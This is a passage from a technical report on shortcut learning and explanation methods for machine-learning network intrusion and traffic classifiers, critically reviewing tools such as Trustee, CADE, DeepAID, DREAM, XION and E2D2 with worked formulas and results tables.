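A shortcut is a pattern that predicts labels in one dataset but is unrelated to the behaviour a model is supposed to recognise. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) introduce Trustee, a tool for finding shortcuts. They argue that methods such as SHAP and LIME are unsuitable for this because they explain only individual decisions and may mislead, depending on which examples someone looks at.

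Trustee trains a decision tree to imitate the model's outputs instead of the true labels. It repeats this many times on different samples, selects a tree that agrees well with the others, and prunes it to a few branches that an expert can read. The expert then has to judge whether the branches make sense.

Jacobs and colleagues examined a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic with almost perfect published results. A decision tree with three tests, each on a single byte, reproduced all its decisions. Those bytes had nothing to do with VPNs. The recordings of ordinary traffic all included a header with the hardware addresses of network cards, but about 90% of the VPN recordings did not. Without the header, the later bytes moved to earlier positions, so the same position held a protocol number in one class and part of a hardware address in the other.

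The researchers then changed those three bytes, and the network's accuracy didn't fall. Its performance dropped to about the level of a coin flip only when they altered the first 128 bytes. The network had many equivalent shortcuts, and the tree included some of them. An explanation can therefore match every decision a model makes without identifying any feature the model depends on. Trustee's broader finding, that the dataset made the task far too easy, was still correct.

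Another case involved Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. A classifier trained on the 2017 dataset that Corsini and Yang also used identified every Heartbleed flow in its test data. Trustee traced this to the size of the server's largest packet and, when Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature, to the total time between the server's packets. Both values were unusually high because the attacker in the recordings had never closed the connection between messages. The researchers generated 1,000 new Heartbleed flows that did close the connection, and the classifier missed all of them.

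The researchers found a third shortcut in a model that reads individual header bits. The model relied on the time-to-live field (TTL), which each router reduces by one as it forwards a packet. The attacks in the dataset came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, so TTL largely separated the two. When the researchers tested the model on attacks against a university campus, the model's average F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.28.

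Trustee also works on anomaly scores. Jacobs and colleagues applied it to Kitsune on traffic from the Mirai botnet and found that the score depended mainly on how many packets arrived in a given time. When they spaced out the attack packets, the scores fell to the level of harmless traffic. High packet volume is a real feature of some Mirai activity, so this shortcut is more reasonable than the others. But an attacker could evade detection by sending packets more slowly.

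These cases come from the few published models that Jacobs and colleagues could fully reproduce, which they say are not representative of the field. The results may also depend on the explanation method. In an earlier paper on deep-learning intrusion detection, Kumar and Thing (2024) compared Trustee with SHAP and found that the two conflicted on most of the detectors tested. Some conflict is expected because Trustee summarises a whole model, while SHAP explains one decision at a time. But a maintainer with two conflicting lists of features still has to find out which ones the model uses, and the surest way is to change those features and check whether the model's output changes.

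### Hiding the identifiers

Cherepanov and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a convolutional neural network (CNN) that identified 15 applications from the first 600 bytes of each packet. They trained it with the IP addresses hidden. The CNN was 93.6% accurate when they hid only the addresses in the test. When they also hid the port numbers and the TCP sequence and acknowledgement numbers, its accuracy fell to 50.2%.

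Accuracy was 87.9% in an intermediate test, but the paper is inconsistent about which fields that test hid. The results table lists sequence and acknowledgement numbers, while its caption indicates that ports were hidden first. If the table is right, hiding those numbers lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and then hiding the ports lowered it by another 38. If the caption is right, hiding the ports caused the 6-point drop and hiding the numbers caused the 38-point drop. The total drop is the same either way, so the experiment shows that the CNN relied heavily on these fields as a group, but not which of them mattered more.

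The fall may also exaggerate the CNN's reliance on them. Packets with these fields hidden look unlike anything in its training data, so some of the errors could come from the masking itself, a weakness SHAP and LIME share. A new CNN trained with all the fields hidden from the start reached 91.1%. Other bytes evidently contained enough information to identify the applications, although some of it could be further shortcuts, as in the VPN case.

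A model trained only on ports and the sequence number reached 93.3% accuracy, almost matching the original CNN. This is the stronger evidence because nothing was hidden from that model during the test, so masking can't explain the result. Such accuracy is possible because 87% of the dataset's combinations of source port, destination port and protocol each belong to only one application. Many studies also split such data packet by packet, so packets from the same flow appear in both training and test data. A model can then identify the application by recognising the flow, without learning how the application behaves.

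Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias in the Shadows* that what an explanation reveals depends on the chosen model and explanation method. They instead look for shortcuts directly in the data, measuring how strongly each packet field predicts the label and then having experts judge whether the strongest connections make sense. This can find a shortcut before anyone trains a model, but it could miss shortcuts that depend on two fields together, because each field might predict nothing on its own.

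The byte experiments with Traffic-Explainer raise a similar doubt. Ponraj and colleagues swapped the most important bytes between traffic from different countries, and several classifiers changed their predictions to match, including some that the tool had not used to choose the bytes. They conclude that these bytes truly characterise traffic from each country. But different classifiers trained on the same recordings could easily learn the same shortcut, and swapping the bytes would then change all their predictions.

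An accurate explanation of a shortcut doesn't help an analyst judge a flow. A faithful attribution to the sequence number doesn't show which program sent an upload or whether anyone approved it. Explanations of OOD scores can have the same problem. A detector trained on the 2017 recordings might flag a flow because its packets passed through an unusual number of routers, and the attribution to TTL would be accurate whether the flow was a backup or a theft.

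The same attribution could be very useful to a maintainer, who might remove the field and retrain the model. If the new attributions pointed to volume or timing, they would at least describe something the computer did.

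## Explaining a flow by its distance from known traffic

Attribution methods compare a flow with a baseline that an engineer may have accepted by default. Other methods choose known traffic that resembles the unfamiliar flow, then look for the features that separate the two. An early example, *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), aims to explain individual "drifting samples", which this report calls out-of-distribution inputs. It correctly explains the detector's distance score rather than the classifier's label. It is less useful for triage, mainly because the nearest known class is often the wrong comparison.

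### How CADE measures distance

CADE trains a neural network of its own, which shares nothing with the classifier except the labelled training data. The network is an autoencoder with an extra training objective. For network flows, it compresses 83 inputs into three numbers, and training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* [ (1 − *y*) *d*² + *y* max(0, *m* − *d*)² ]

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second, the contrastive loss, is computed on pairs of flows. *d* is the distance between the compressed versions of the two flows, and *y* is 0 if they belong to the same class and 1 if they don't. Yang and colleagues set the margin *m* to 10 and the weight *λ* to 0.1. Two video flows that are 4 apart add 4² = 16 to the bracket. A video flow and a browsing flow that are 4 apart add (10 − 4)² = 36, but they add nothing once they are 10 or more apart. Training therefore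 pulls each class into a tight cluster and pushes the clusters apart.

CADE then finds the centroid, or average position, of each class and measures how far a new flow lies from it. Some classes are more spread out than others, so a fixed cut-off would be unfair to them. CADE instead uses the median absolute deviation (MAD):

*A* = |*d* − *d̃*| / MAD, where MAD = 1.4826 × median |*d_j* − *d̃*|

The *d_j* are the distances of the class's training flows from their centroid, and *d̃* is the median of those distances. The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Suppose five training flows lie 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 from the centroid. The median distance is 1.0, the median deviation from it is 0.1, and the MAD is 0.148. A new flow at a distance of 5 scores 4 / 0.148 = 27. CADE flags a flow if its score exceeds 3.5 for every class.

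Because the formula takes the absolute difference, a flow exactly on this centroid would score 1.0 / 0.148 = 6.7 and count as unfamiliar, even though it is as typical as a flow can be. This probably does little harm, because CADE ranks flagged flows by their distance from the nearest centroid and would put this one last.

Yang and colleagues tested detection on a tenth of the traffic from several days of the 2018 dataset, withholding each of three attacks in turn. CADE's average F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary autoencoder. These are best-case figures because they assume that an analyst works down the ranked list and stops where F1 is highest. Performance also varied with the margin *m*, with average F1 scores of 0.72, 0.96, 0.77 and 0.98 at margins of 5, 10, 15 and 20. The margin affects the distances that the explanations describe, but an engineer has no obvious way to know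 the right value before a new attack arrives.

### Swapping features with a reference flow

CADE explains a flagged flow by looking for a small set of features that account for the flow's distance from the nearest centroid. It tests a feature by replacing its value with the value from a reference flow and measuring how much the distance changes. The reference is the training flow closest to the centroid, because the centroid itself is a position in the compressed space and has no byte count or duration. Using values from a real flow also avoids impossible values, such as a protocol halfway between TCP and UDP.

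The search minimises

E[ ‖*f*(*x′*) − *c*‖ ] + *λ*₁ ( ‖*s*‖₁ + ‖*s*‖₂ ), with *x′* = *x* ⊙ (1 − *s*) + *r* ⊙ *s*

Here *x* is the flow, *r* the reference, *c* the centroid and *f* the network that compresses a flow. The vector *s* has one entry per feature, which is 1 if CADE takes the reference's value and 0 if it keeps the original. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. The first term is the distance that remains after the swap. The second is a penalty equal to *λ*₁(*k* + √*k*) when *k* features are swapped.

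An invented example with three features, each scaled from 0 to 1, illustrates the trade-off. The flow has values of 0.90 for bytes sent, 0.80 for duration and 0.35 for the mean gap between packets. The reference lies exactly on the centroid and has values of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 for the same features. For simplicity, *f* multiplies each feature by 10, and *λ*₁ is 0.5.

| Features swapped | Remaining distance | Penalty | Total |
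|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.01 | 0 | 10.01 |
| Bytes sent | 6.02 | 1.00 | 7.02 |
| Duration | 8.02 | 1.00 | 9.02 |
| Bytes sent and duration | 0.50 | 1.71 | 2.21 |
| All three | 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

The explanation is bytes sent and duration, because swapping the gap as well would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the distance. Yang and colleagues used a much smaller *λ*₁ of 0.001, which would put the gap on the list too. At that setting, a feature is listed if swapping it reduces the distance by just over 0.001, so the lists can easily become long.

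With 83 features there are about 10²⁵ combinations, too many to try. CADE gives each feature a probability of being swapped and adjusts the probabilities step by step, using a smooth approximation of the yes-or-no choice to swap each feature. One explanation took 3.2 seconds on average, so explaining the 500,000 daily flags in the earlier example of a large network would take over 18 days of computing.

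Yang and colleagues also tried explaining the boundary between known and unfamiliar samples, as methods for ordinary classifiers do. This worked poorly because unfamiliar samples can lie so far from the boundary that small changes don't bring them near it. In the supplement to *CADE*, a version that ranked features by gradient did about as well as choosing them at random. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while a distant flow needs large ones.

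### Much closer, but still outside

The main test of these explanations used two kinds of input that the detector had not trained on. One was Infiltration traffic from the 2018 dataset, in which an attacker emails a malicious file and then scans for weaknesses from the infected computer. The other was FakeDoc, a family of Android malware. The researchers swapped the features that each method chose, then recorded the remaining distance and how often the altered input crossed into the known region. They had each method choose as many features as CADE did, an average of 16.2 of 83 for flows and 44.7 of 1,340 for malware. COIN, one of the methods compared, explains an outlier by fitting simple classifiers that separate it from its neighbours.

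| Features chosen by | Infiltration: mean distance | Infiltration: crossed | FakeDoc: mean distance | FakeDoc: crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | 11.7 | | 5.36 | |
| Random choice | 11.5 | 0% | 5.42 | 0% |
| Boundary method | 6.2 | 0.41% | 3.96 | 0% |
| COIN | 8.9 | 0% | 6.22 | 0% |
| CADE | 2.3 | 1.41% | 0.065 | 97.64% |

For Infiltration flows, CADE's features removed 80% of the distance, but hardly any of the altered flows entered the known region. A plot in the supplement helps explain this by showing that known flows lie within about 0.2 of their nearest centroid, while flows from the withheld attacks lie roughly 3 to 18 away. The altered flows were still 2.3 away on average, more than ten times as far as a typical known flow. The standard deviation was 3.2, so some must have ended up much closer and others much further away.

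The drop in distance shows that the chosen features contribute heavily to the score. CADE's search minimises this same distance, so it was bound to do well on this measure. But swapping 16 random features barely changed the distance, so the comparison with random choice is still informative.

Crossing is a stricter test that checks whether the listed features are enough to account for the verdict. For almost all of the Infiltration flows, they weren't. Even if an analyst found an innocent reason for every listed feature in these flows, the detector would still have flagged them because of features that aren't on the list. The list gives a fair account of which features contribute most to the distance, but it doesn't explain well why a flow was flagged rather than accepted.

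Yang and colleagues respond that crossing is very hard in this setting and that distance is the better guide. This is a reasonable point, since an explanation can be useful without being complete. But the FakeDoc result shows that near-complete explanations are possible for some data, and anyone who read only that result would expect far too much of the method on network flows. Changing the penalty did not help either, with between 1.4% and 2.0% of Infiltration flows crossing at settings from 0.0001 to 0.1. The largest penalty gave the highest crossing rate but also the largest mean distance, so the two measures can rank explanations differently.

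### One flow, eighteen features

For malware, the explanations make sense. FakeDoc secretly signs victims up to premium text-message services, and many of the 42 features that CADE picked for one FakeDoc sample concern permission to read, write or send text messages. The nearest known family, GingerMaster, does not usually make money this way. Each feature already has a meaning, so a reader with a report on the malware can follow the list.

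The supplement to *CADE* includes one network flow, again from Infiltration. Its nearest class was Hulk, a tool that floods web servers with requests. CADE picked 18 features, and the researchers added arrows to show whether each value was higher or lower than at the centre of the Hulk class. The seven packet-size statistics were all higher, and the four gaps between packets were all lower. The flow also received more data relative to what it sent, and sent fewer packets per second.

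Yang and colleagues read most of these as signs of port scanning, which is doubtful. A scan tries many ports, and each port counts as a separate flow, so scanning usually produces many short flows with small packets. This flow had more packets than a Hulk flood, and they were larger. Yang and colleagues also cite the PSH flag, which some scans set, but ordinary traffic that carries data sets it too. An analyst who didn't know that the flow was labelled Infiltration could reasonably conclude that it was a normal exchange with a server, because most normal exchanges differ from a flood in the same ways.

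The eighteenth feature was the timestamp. The researchers call it the only wrongly selected feature, because the date of an attack is not a characteristic of the attack. But the search selects features that move the flow towards the centroid, so its selection suggests that the detector's distance depends on the timestamp. If so, the explanation was right, and the detector had learned a shortcut from Infiltration being recorded at a different time from the other traffic. Because the penalty is so small, the dependence may be slight. It still casts some doubt on the detection results, especially as Corsini and Yang found Infiltration hard to distinguish from other traffic on the features they used. Seeing "timestamp" on the list would not help an analyst, but a maintainer should remove the feature and rerun the test.

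### Constructing a normal flow

*DeepAID* (2021) is a system for explaining detectors that train only on normal data. Such a detector has no classes to choose from, so the question becomes why the flow doesn't count as normal. DeepAID answers it by constructing a reference close to the flow, where CADE takes a typical one from the training data. In simplified form, for a detector that scores flows by reconstruction error *E* with threshold *t*, it searches for the reference *x** that minimises

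max(0, *E*(*x**) − (*t* − *ε*)) + *λ* ‖*x** − *x*‖₀

The first term is zero once the detector accepts the reference by a small margin *ε*. The second counts the features that differ from those of the original flow *x*. Each feature must also stay between 0 and 1, the range of the scaled data. The explanation lists the few features that had to change, with their old and new values.

The method builds the crossing test into its search. In the DeepAID evaluation, its references turned more anomalies into accepted inputs than CADE's explanations or references taken from the training data did. Both this result and CADE's success in reducing distance are unsurprising, because each method optimizes for the measure on which it did well. But when a verdict depends on a threshold, changes that would reverse it come closer to a full explanation than changes that only reduce distance.

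DeepAID also presents its results in a practical way. For Kitsune, the detector that scores traffic by reconstruction error, it shows the anomaly's value for each chosen feature beside the reference's value, in real units. In one case, this comparison helped the researchers trace a false alarm to a bug in the software that calculated the features. The case suggests that such explanations can be very useful to maintainers, and that measurement faults deserve serious attention as a cause of unfamiliar flows.

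The researchers did not test DeepAID with operators. A second part of the system stores experts' judgements of past anomalies so that it can recognise similar ones, but the researchers used dataset labels instead of real experts' judgements. They acknowledge that its usefulness may depend on the operators' skill. Analysts did not read CADE's explanations during its evaluation either.

A constructed reference can describe an impossible flow even when every feature is within range, since the byte count could contradict the packet count. Using only references that the detector accepts as normal offers some protection, because a good autoencoder should reconstruct contradictory records badly. A reference just inside the threshold can also be uninformative, as with the 700 MB version of the office computer's upload.

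A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to an input that would have produced a different output. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) generates these explanations with a diffusion model, a type of model better known for producing images. For a flow that a classifier labels as an intrusion, it creates a similar flow that the classifier would label as normal. It then uses decision trees to condense many of these pairs into rules that could help block attacks. But the rules explain the classifier's label, which may be unreliable when the flow is OOD.

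### A detector separate from the classifier

CADE is independent of the classifier, which is convenient because a company can add it without changing a working system. He, Lei and colleagues (2024) argue in *DREAM* that this independence is also a flaw, because a separate autoencoder may ignore the patterns the classifier relies on and so miss the samples on which it will fail.

DREAM also uses a contrastive autoencoder, but trains it so that the classifier gives a sample and its reconstruction similar class probabilities. The drift score rises if the classifier's confidence on a new sample is low or its output changes after reconstruction. Some of the compressed numbers represent named behaviours, such as remote control or stealing information, so explanations can list behaviours instead of raw features. The explanations compare the sample with the predicted class rather than the nearest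 centroid.

He et al. tested detection with three Android malware classifiers. CADE roughly matched DREAM on the simplest, but its performance fell by as much as 26.5% on those with more complex inputs. They attribute this to CADE's independence from the classifier. However, the classifiers also use different features, including lists of permissions and raw sequences of program instructions. CADE may have done worse because distances are harder to learn from instruction sequences, regardless of how the classifier uses them.

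In another test, CADE's average AUROC was 0.645, almost the same as the 0.647 for softmax confidence. By 2020, the last year of data, it had fallen to 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. However, the researchers counted a sample as drifting if the classifier got it wrong, which is a sensible way to choose samples for retraining but doesn't measure whether they are unlike the training data. In the earlier example, a classifier recognises file transfers by packet size alone. A transfer that lasts ten times longer than any in the training data is out of distribution, but the classifier still labels it correctly. If CADE correctly flagged that transfer, this test would count the flag as an error.

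The objection is therefore strongest when the warning is meant to show that a label is unreliable, which an analyst needs to know before following the playbook for that label. A detector that ignores the classifier may serve just as well for an analyst who wants to know what is odd about the traffic, as long as the explanation makes clear whether it describes the detector or the classifier.

He and colleagues also compared explanations, and their results repeat the conflict between distance and crossing:

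| Explanation method | Share of distance removed | Crossing score |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Integrated Gradients on the drift score | 0.355 | 0.228 |
| CADE | 0.974 | 0.173 |
| DREAM | 0.974 | 0.331 |

The crossing score is the share of training samples whose drift scores are at least as high as the altered sample's. CADE removed nearly all of the distance but still scored below Integrated Gradients on crossing, so He and colleagues conclude that distance is the less reliable measure. But their crossing score uses DREAM's drift score, which CADE's search doesn't try to reduce. The crossing score also works like a p-value, so 0.173 is better than it looks. An ordinary training sample would average about 0.5, and a detector that rejects 5% of known samples would accept a sample that scored 0.173.

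DREAM hasn't been shown to work on network flows, and behaviours would be harder to define for them. The researchers took each malware family's behaviours from threat reports, which don't exist for ordinary software such as a payroll program. The approach looks most promising for maintainers. In one test that used dataset labels in place of human experts, retraining on ten labelled samples gave an F1 of 0.17 with the usual method and 0.81 with DREAM, which also corrects the behaviours. With 100 samples, the scores were 0.92 and 0.98.

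Much of the later work on explaining drift also studies malware. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes three such projects. One applies Integrated Gradients to a drift score. The other two compare sets of rules, one across time periods and the other between original malware and artificially evolved versions. Network research uses CADE mainly as a detector. *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses CADE's score as a baseline for choosing which flows an analyst should label, a task that doesn't need an explanation.

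### Ranges and broken relationships

Two systems from 2026 avoid a separate explanation step. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder to output a range for each important feature instead of a score. For example, one benign web flow might produce the rule that the mean packet length is between 430 and 610 bytes and the number of packets sent is between 9 and 22. A flow that fits none of the rules triggers an alert, and the explanation lists the conditions the flow breaks in the nearest rule.

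The explanation always matches the detector because both use the same rules. By contrast, Fu and colleagues found that rules extracted from an existing detector gave different results from it on up to 7.17% of flows. The ranges are also in ordinary units. There were 15,850 rules on the 2017 dataset, so the nearest one can be much more specific than the centre of a class.

IDSForge would do little to explain the office computer's upload. It protects an organisation's own services and learns a separate set of rules for each destination server, since traffic to one server tends to be stable. It has no rules for a server that nobody in the company has contacted before. IDSForge also treats every flow that fits no rule as malicious, an inference that an OOD verdict doesn't justify.

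Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *XION*, compare a flow with what its own features would normally imply. From benign traffic, their method learns which features are directly related and trains a simple model to predict each one from the others it is related to. The violation score for feature *i* is

*v_i* = |*x_i* − *x̂_i*| / *σ_i*

where *x̂_i* is the predicted value and *σ_i* the typical size of the prediction error on benign traffic. In the earlier two-feature example, duration and bytes sent had a correlation of 0.8, and the flow was 4 standard deviations above average in duration and 2 in bytes. Leaving aside some preprocessing, the model would predict 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for duration, with a typical error of 0.6. The violation is 2.4 / 0.6 = 4. For bytes sent it is |2 − 3.2| / 0.6 = 2.

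In plain terms, the flow lasted much longer than its volume would suggest. An analyst can use that statement, and it doesn't depend on choosing a class. The absolute value discards the direction, as squaring does in a distance score, but a tool could easily keep the sign. A more serious limit is that a flow can be extreme without breaking any relationship between features. With both features at 4, each violation is only 0.8 / 0.6 = 1.3. A very large upload that takes a correspondingly long time would therefore look almost normal, and data theft could easily take that form.

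Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also track the order in which relationships break during an attack. They rightly don't claim that the first relationship to break is the cause, because a broken relationship between duration and volume doesn't even show which of the two is abnormal.

### Whether the nearest class is the right comparison

The nearest class is a good reference when the unfamiliar flow is a variant of something known. If a classifier was trained on password guessing against FTP and the new flow is password guessing against SSH, the resemblance gives the analyst a likely explanation and perhaps a playbook. Here the similarities matter at least as much as the differences. CADE leaves them out because, before its search begins, it discards any feature whose value matches the reference.

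This comparison also helps maintainers decide whether new traffic belongs in an existing class or needs its own, because it identifies the features that separate the traffic from the closest class.

For most triage decisions, the nearest known class is the wrong comparison. Nothing in CADE's training ensures that an unfamiliar flow will land near the class it most resembles in behaviour. The contrastive loss arranges only the known classes, and it stops pushing two of them apart once the distance between them reaches the margin. The Infiltration flow that landed nearest to Hulk may have done so for reasons that don't matter to an analyst. Nobody had suggested that the flow was a flood, so a list of how it differed from one was irrelevant.

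The classes can also be too broad. An intrusion classifier may put browsing, email, backups and video calls into a single benign class. The training flow closest to the centre of that class might be a short web request, and the office computer's upload would differ from it in nearly every feature. A classifier with a separate class for file transfers would give a better comparison, but the explanation would still be "larger and longer than a typical file transfer", which could describe either a backup or a theft.

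Showing individual flows would avoid some of this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025), which works on images, retrieves the closest training examples from the predicted class and from other classes. The detector has already calculated the distances, so this adds almost no computing time. Yang and colleagues measured distance from centroids because a few odd training samples can distort a comparison with the nearest ones. That reason is sound for detection, but an odd training flow may be the most helpful one to see in an explanation, particularly if it was an earlier backup.

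An engineer could also keep CADE's search but change the reference, for example to the same computer's largest upload last month. The search could then identify the features that set today's flow apart from that upload. The result would no longer explain why the detector flagged the flow, because the detector never processed last month's upload, so a tool would have to present it as a separate finding. This finding would usually be more useful for triage than an explanation of why the flow was flagged.

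Explanations can be repetitive whichever reference is used. CADE ranks all flagged samples in one list, so a single software update could produce thousands of nearly identical explanations. Yang and colleagues suggest clustering the samples so that analysts need to examine only a few from each cluster.

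## Explaining a change across many flows

When a company installs a new backup client on 400 computers, an OOD detector may flag hundreds of flows that all come from one event. Explaining them as a group is usually better than explaining each flow separately, which would give the analyst the same answer hundreds of times and leave out the most useful fact, how much the flows have in common. But existing methods mostly identify which features changed, not why the traffic changed, and a summary that describes most of a group well can hide an attack inside it.

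### What many flows can show

The office computer's 1.2 GB upload was hard to interpret until the analyst learned that eleven other computers had sent between 0.7 and 2 GB to the same server. With twelve flows, the analyst can see which features vary and which stay the same. Suppose the uploads lasted from 35 to 90 minutes, but all began within five minutes of one another and had nearly the same packet sizes. Volume and duration dominated the explanation of the single flow, but they now seem to reflect only how many files each person keeps. The shared server and similar start times suggest that scheduled software made the uploads.

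A group of flows can also reveal changes too small to notice in one flow. If an update shortens the average gap between packets by a fifth of a standard deviation, no single flow will look odd. But the average across 400 independent flows varies by chance by only a twentieth of a standard deviation, so the change is four times as large as the noise. Gradual changes, such as the spread of larger encryption keys after Apple released iOS 26, may be visible only across a group. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a toolkit for checking data, treats drift detection, which judges a whole batch, as a separate task from OOD detection, which judges single items.

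Grouping would also save a lot of work. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes two months of traffic from an enterprise network, in which 1,357 of 42,875 sampled flows (3.2%) in the second month had shifted from the first. Checking those flows at ten minutes each would take 226 hours. If they fell into 15 groups, an analyst could spend an hour on each group and finish in two working days.

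An imprecise detector would supply groups that contain many mistakes. In a test of local drift, which affects only part of the data, the paper's own detector had a macro-recall of 84% but a macro-precision of 50%. Because macro-precision normally averages the precision for drifted and unchanged flows, a value of 50% alongside an overall accuracy of 81% suggests that very few of the flows reported as drifted had really drifted. On global drift, the detector's macro-precision was 82%.

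OOD scores are a poor basis for grouping flows, because an overnight login session and a large upload can have the same score. Feature attributions would separate those two, but not a backup from a theft with the same traffic pattern. To tell the backup from the theft, the analyst needs to group by something closer to the cause, such as the destination server or the program that opened the connection.

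### What a group can hide

Suppose a group of flagged flows contains 4,000 caused by a software update and three uploads that are data theft. An analyst who checks 20 flows at random has about a 1.5% chance of picking at least one of the three, and would have to check more than 2,500 to have a 95% chance. The analyst would probably find 20 harmless flows, conclude that the update explains everything and close the whole group. Handling the alerts separately would have given someone a chance to notice the theft.

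Checking one field in every flow finds exceptions much better than inspecting a few flows in full. If 4,000 of the flows went to the software vendor's servers and three went elsewhere, a list of destinations would reveal the three. A group explanation should therefore include the flows that fit it worst, along with what most of the flows share. A destination check could still miss a thief who uploads to the same cloud service as the backup client.

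Positive and negative attributions can also cancel out when averaged. If half the flows in a group are unusually large and half are unusually small, bytes sent might have an attribution of +0.4 in one half and −0.4 in the other. The average is zero, even though every flow is unusual because of its volume. Averaging the absolute values would avoid the cancellation but would also hide that the group contains two different kinds of traffic.

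Another option is to report how much of the traffic is unfamiliar. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) models known data as a set of overlapping clusters, called regimes, and measures the share of data in a time window that lies more than three standard deviations from every regime. On a benchmark of web connections, this share averaged 0.1% in clean windows and 10.1% in windows where 10% of the data were anomalies. An operator would see a statement such as "about 10% of this window matches no known regime".

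The share is much easier to understand than a distance score, and it doesn't hide a minority of unusual flows in an average. But the benchmark was easy, because normal points lay a median of 1.1 standard deviations from the nearest regime, while flagged anomalies lay 10.3 away. The share also can't show whether the unfamiliar tenth has one cause or many. On the invented network with 10 million flows a day, a background level of 0.1% would be 10,000 flows, so three thefts wouldn't noticeably change the share.

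### How E2D2 turns explanations into a drift score

*E2D2* (Nugraha and Bauschert, 2026) uses feature attributions to detect drift as well as to explain it. An autoencoder trained on benign traffic scores each flow by its reconstruction error. An attribution method then divides that score, rather than a classifier's label, among 20 features.

The system processes flows in windows of 500 and moves forward 250 flows at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap by half. For each feature, it takes the median attribution in the window. These 20 medians form what Nugraha and Bauschert call a fingerprint. A benign reference fingerprint comes from the first five windows. The shift in feature *j* is

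*z_j* = (*μ_j* − *μ*₀*_j*) / *m*₀*_j*

where *μ_j* is the feature's median attribution now, *μ*₀*_j* is the reference value, and *m*₀*_j* is the MAD in the reference traffic, calculated without the constant that CADE uses. Dividing by the MAD means that a feature whose attributions always vary widely must change more before it counts as a large shift. The system sets a minimum of 0.05 for the MAD, so that a nearly constant feature doesn't produce enormous values, and limits *z_j* to between −10 and 10.

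The drift score is either the largest absolute shift or the average of the five largest. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds its median in the reference period by more than two MADs. To explain the alarm, it ranks the features by the size of their shifts and lists just enough of them to cover 80% of the total shift.

In an invented example, the shifts add up to 13.0:

| Feature | Shift, ignoring sign | Running share of the total |
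|---|---|---|
| Bytes sent | 9.0 | 69% |
| Duration | 2.4 | 88% |
| Maximum packet size | 0.6 | 92% |
| The other 17 features | 1.0 | 100% |

The explanation would list bytes sent and duration. The drift score would be 9.0 if it used the largest shift, or 2.46 if it used the average of the five largest shifts and the next two were 0.2 and 0.1.

In this list, a shift of 9.0 for bytes sent is a change in that feature's contribution to the anomaly score. An analyst could easily misread it as computers sending nine times as much data, when they may even be sending unusually little. A tool should also report the change in ordinary units, for example that the median upload rose from 3 MB to 40 MB.

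Using medians also makes the system barely able to detect rare attacks. Suppose a feature's attributions follow a bell curve, and an attack shifts the attributions of all its flows in the same direction. If 150 of the 500 flows in a window are attacks, the median can move by up to about 0.8 of a MAD. If only five are attacks, it moves by at most about 0.02, which is less than the roughly 0.08 that chance alone typically causes. One of the tests in *E2D2* replaced 30% of the flows with attacks, which is realistic for a flood but not for a careful data theft.

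### Detection results and false alarms

Nugraha and Bauschert tested 48 versions of E2D2 on five sets of network traffic, with four kinds of drift each. The best version used a variational autoencoder, which represents each flow as a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The table compares it with four other drift detectors. With filtering, the system raises an alarm only after three consecutive windows exceed 1.25 times the usual threshold.

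| Method | F1 | False alarms per 100 windows without drift | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2D2, unfiltered | 0.802 | 45.3 | 0.857 |
| E2D2, filtered | 0.848 | 29.6 | 0.857 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | 0.868 | 25.1 | 0.951 |
| Distance between SHAP explanations | 0.810 | 29.7 | 0.895 |
| Divergence between feature distributions | 0.801 | 23.3 | 0.929 |
| ADWIN, which monitors a single running value | 0.706 | 53.7 | 0.869 |

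The PCA method, which monitors combinations of the raw features, detected drift slightly better than E2D2 and raised fewer false alarms. E2D2 also had the lowest AUROC of the five methods, which means its drift score was the worst at separating drifting windows from ordinary ones. Its second place on F1 depends on the filter. Nugraha and Bauschert chose the filter settings and the best version after seeing results on the same data, and they give no filtered results for the other detectors.

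The F1 of 0.848 is also less impressive than it looks. Drift began halfway through every test, so a detector that raised an alarm for every window would have scored about 0.67. Before filtering, E2D2's default version averaged only 0.587 on one of the five datasets, which contained traffic from internet-connected devices.

Even the filtered version would overwhelm a SOC if nobody changed its settings. A new window begins every 250 flows, so a network with 10 million flows a day would produce 40,000 windows a day. With no drift, 29.6 false alarms per 100 windows would mean nearly 12,000 false alarms a day. Longer windows would reduce that number but delay detection.

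The way E2D2 sets its threshold probably causes many of the false alarms. On a bell curve, about 9% of values lie more than two MADs above the median, so some false alarms are inevitable, but the unfiltered rate was five times that. The five reference windows overlap and cover only 1,500 flows, which is very little traffic for learning what is normal. E2D2 also uses these windows to compute both the fingerprint and the threshold, and windows that helped define the fingerprint will naturally lie closer to it than later ones do.

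The choice of flows to monitor affected detection more than anything else. Using every flow in the window worked best, and using only those with high anomaly scores worked worst, with a difference of 0.13 in average F1. Nugraha and Bauschert suggest that drift changes the anomaly scores, so the set of suspicious flows becomes unstable. A SOC that looks for drift only among flows its OOD detector has flagged might have the same problem. The choice of attribution method made a difference of only 0.02, although the slowest method took about 30 seconds on a test stream that the fastest processed in 0.3 seconds.

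### Does naming the features name a cause?

E2D2's explanations listed only one or two features on average, which covered 88 to 93% of the measured shift. The coverage is less informative than the length, because the method keeps adding features until they cover at least 80%. The shift is also measured in attributions, so high coverage doesn't mean that the list describes most of what changed in the traffic.

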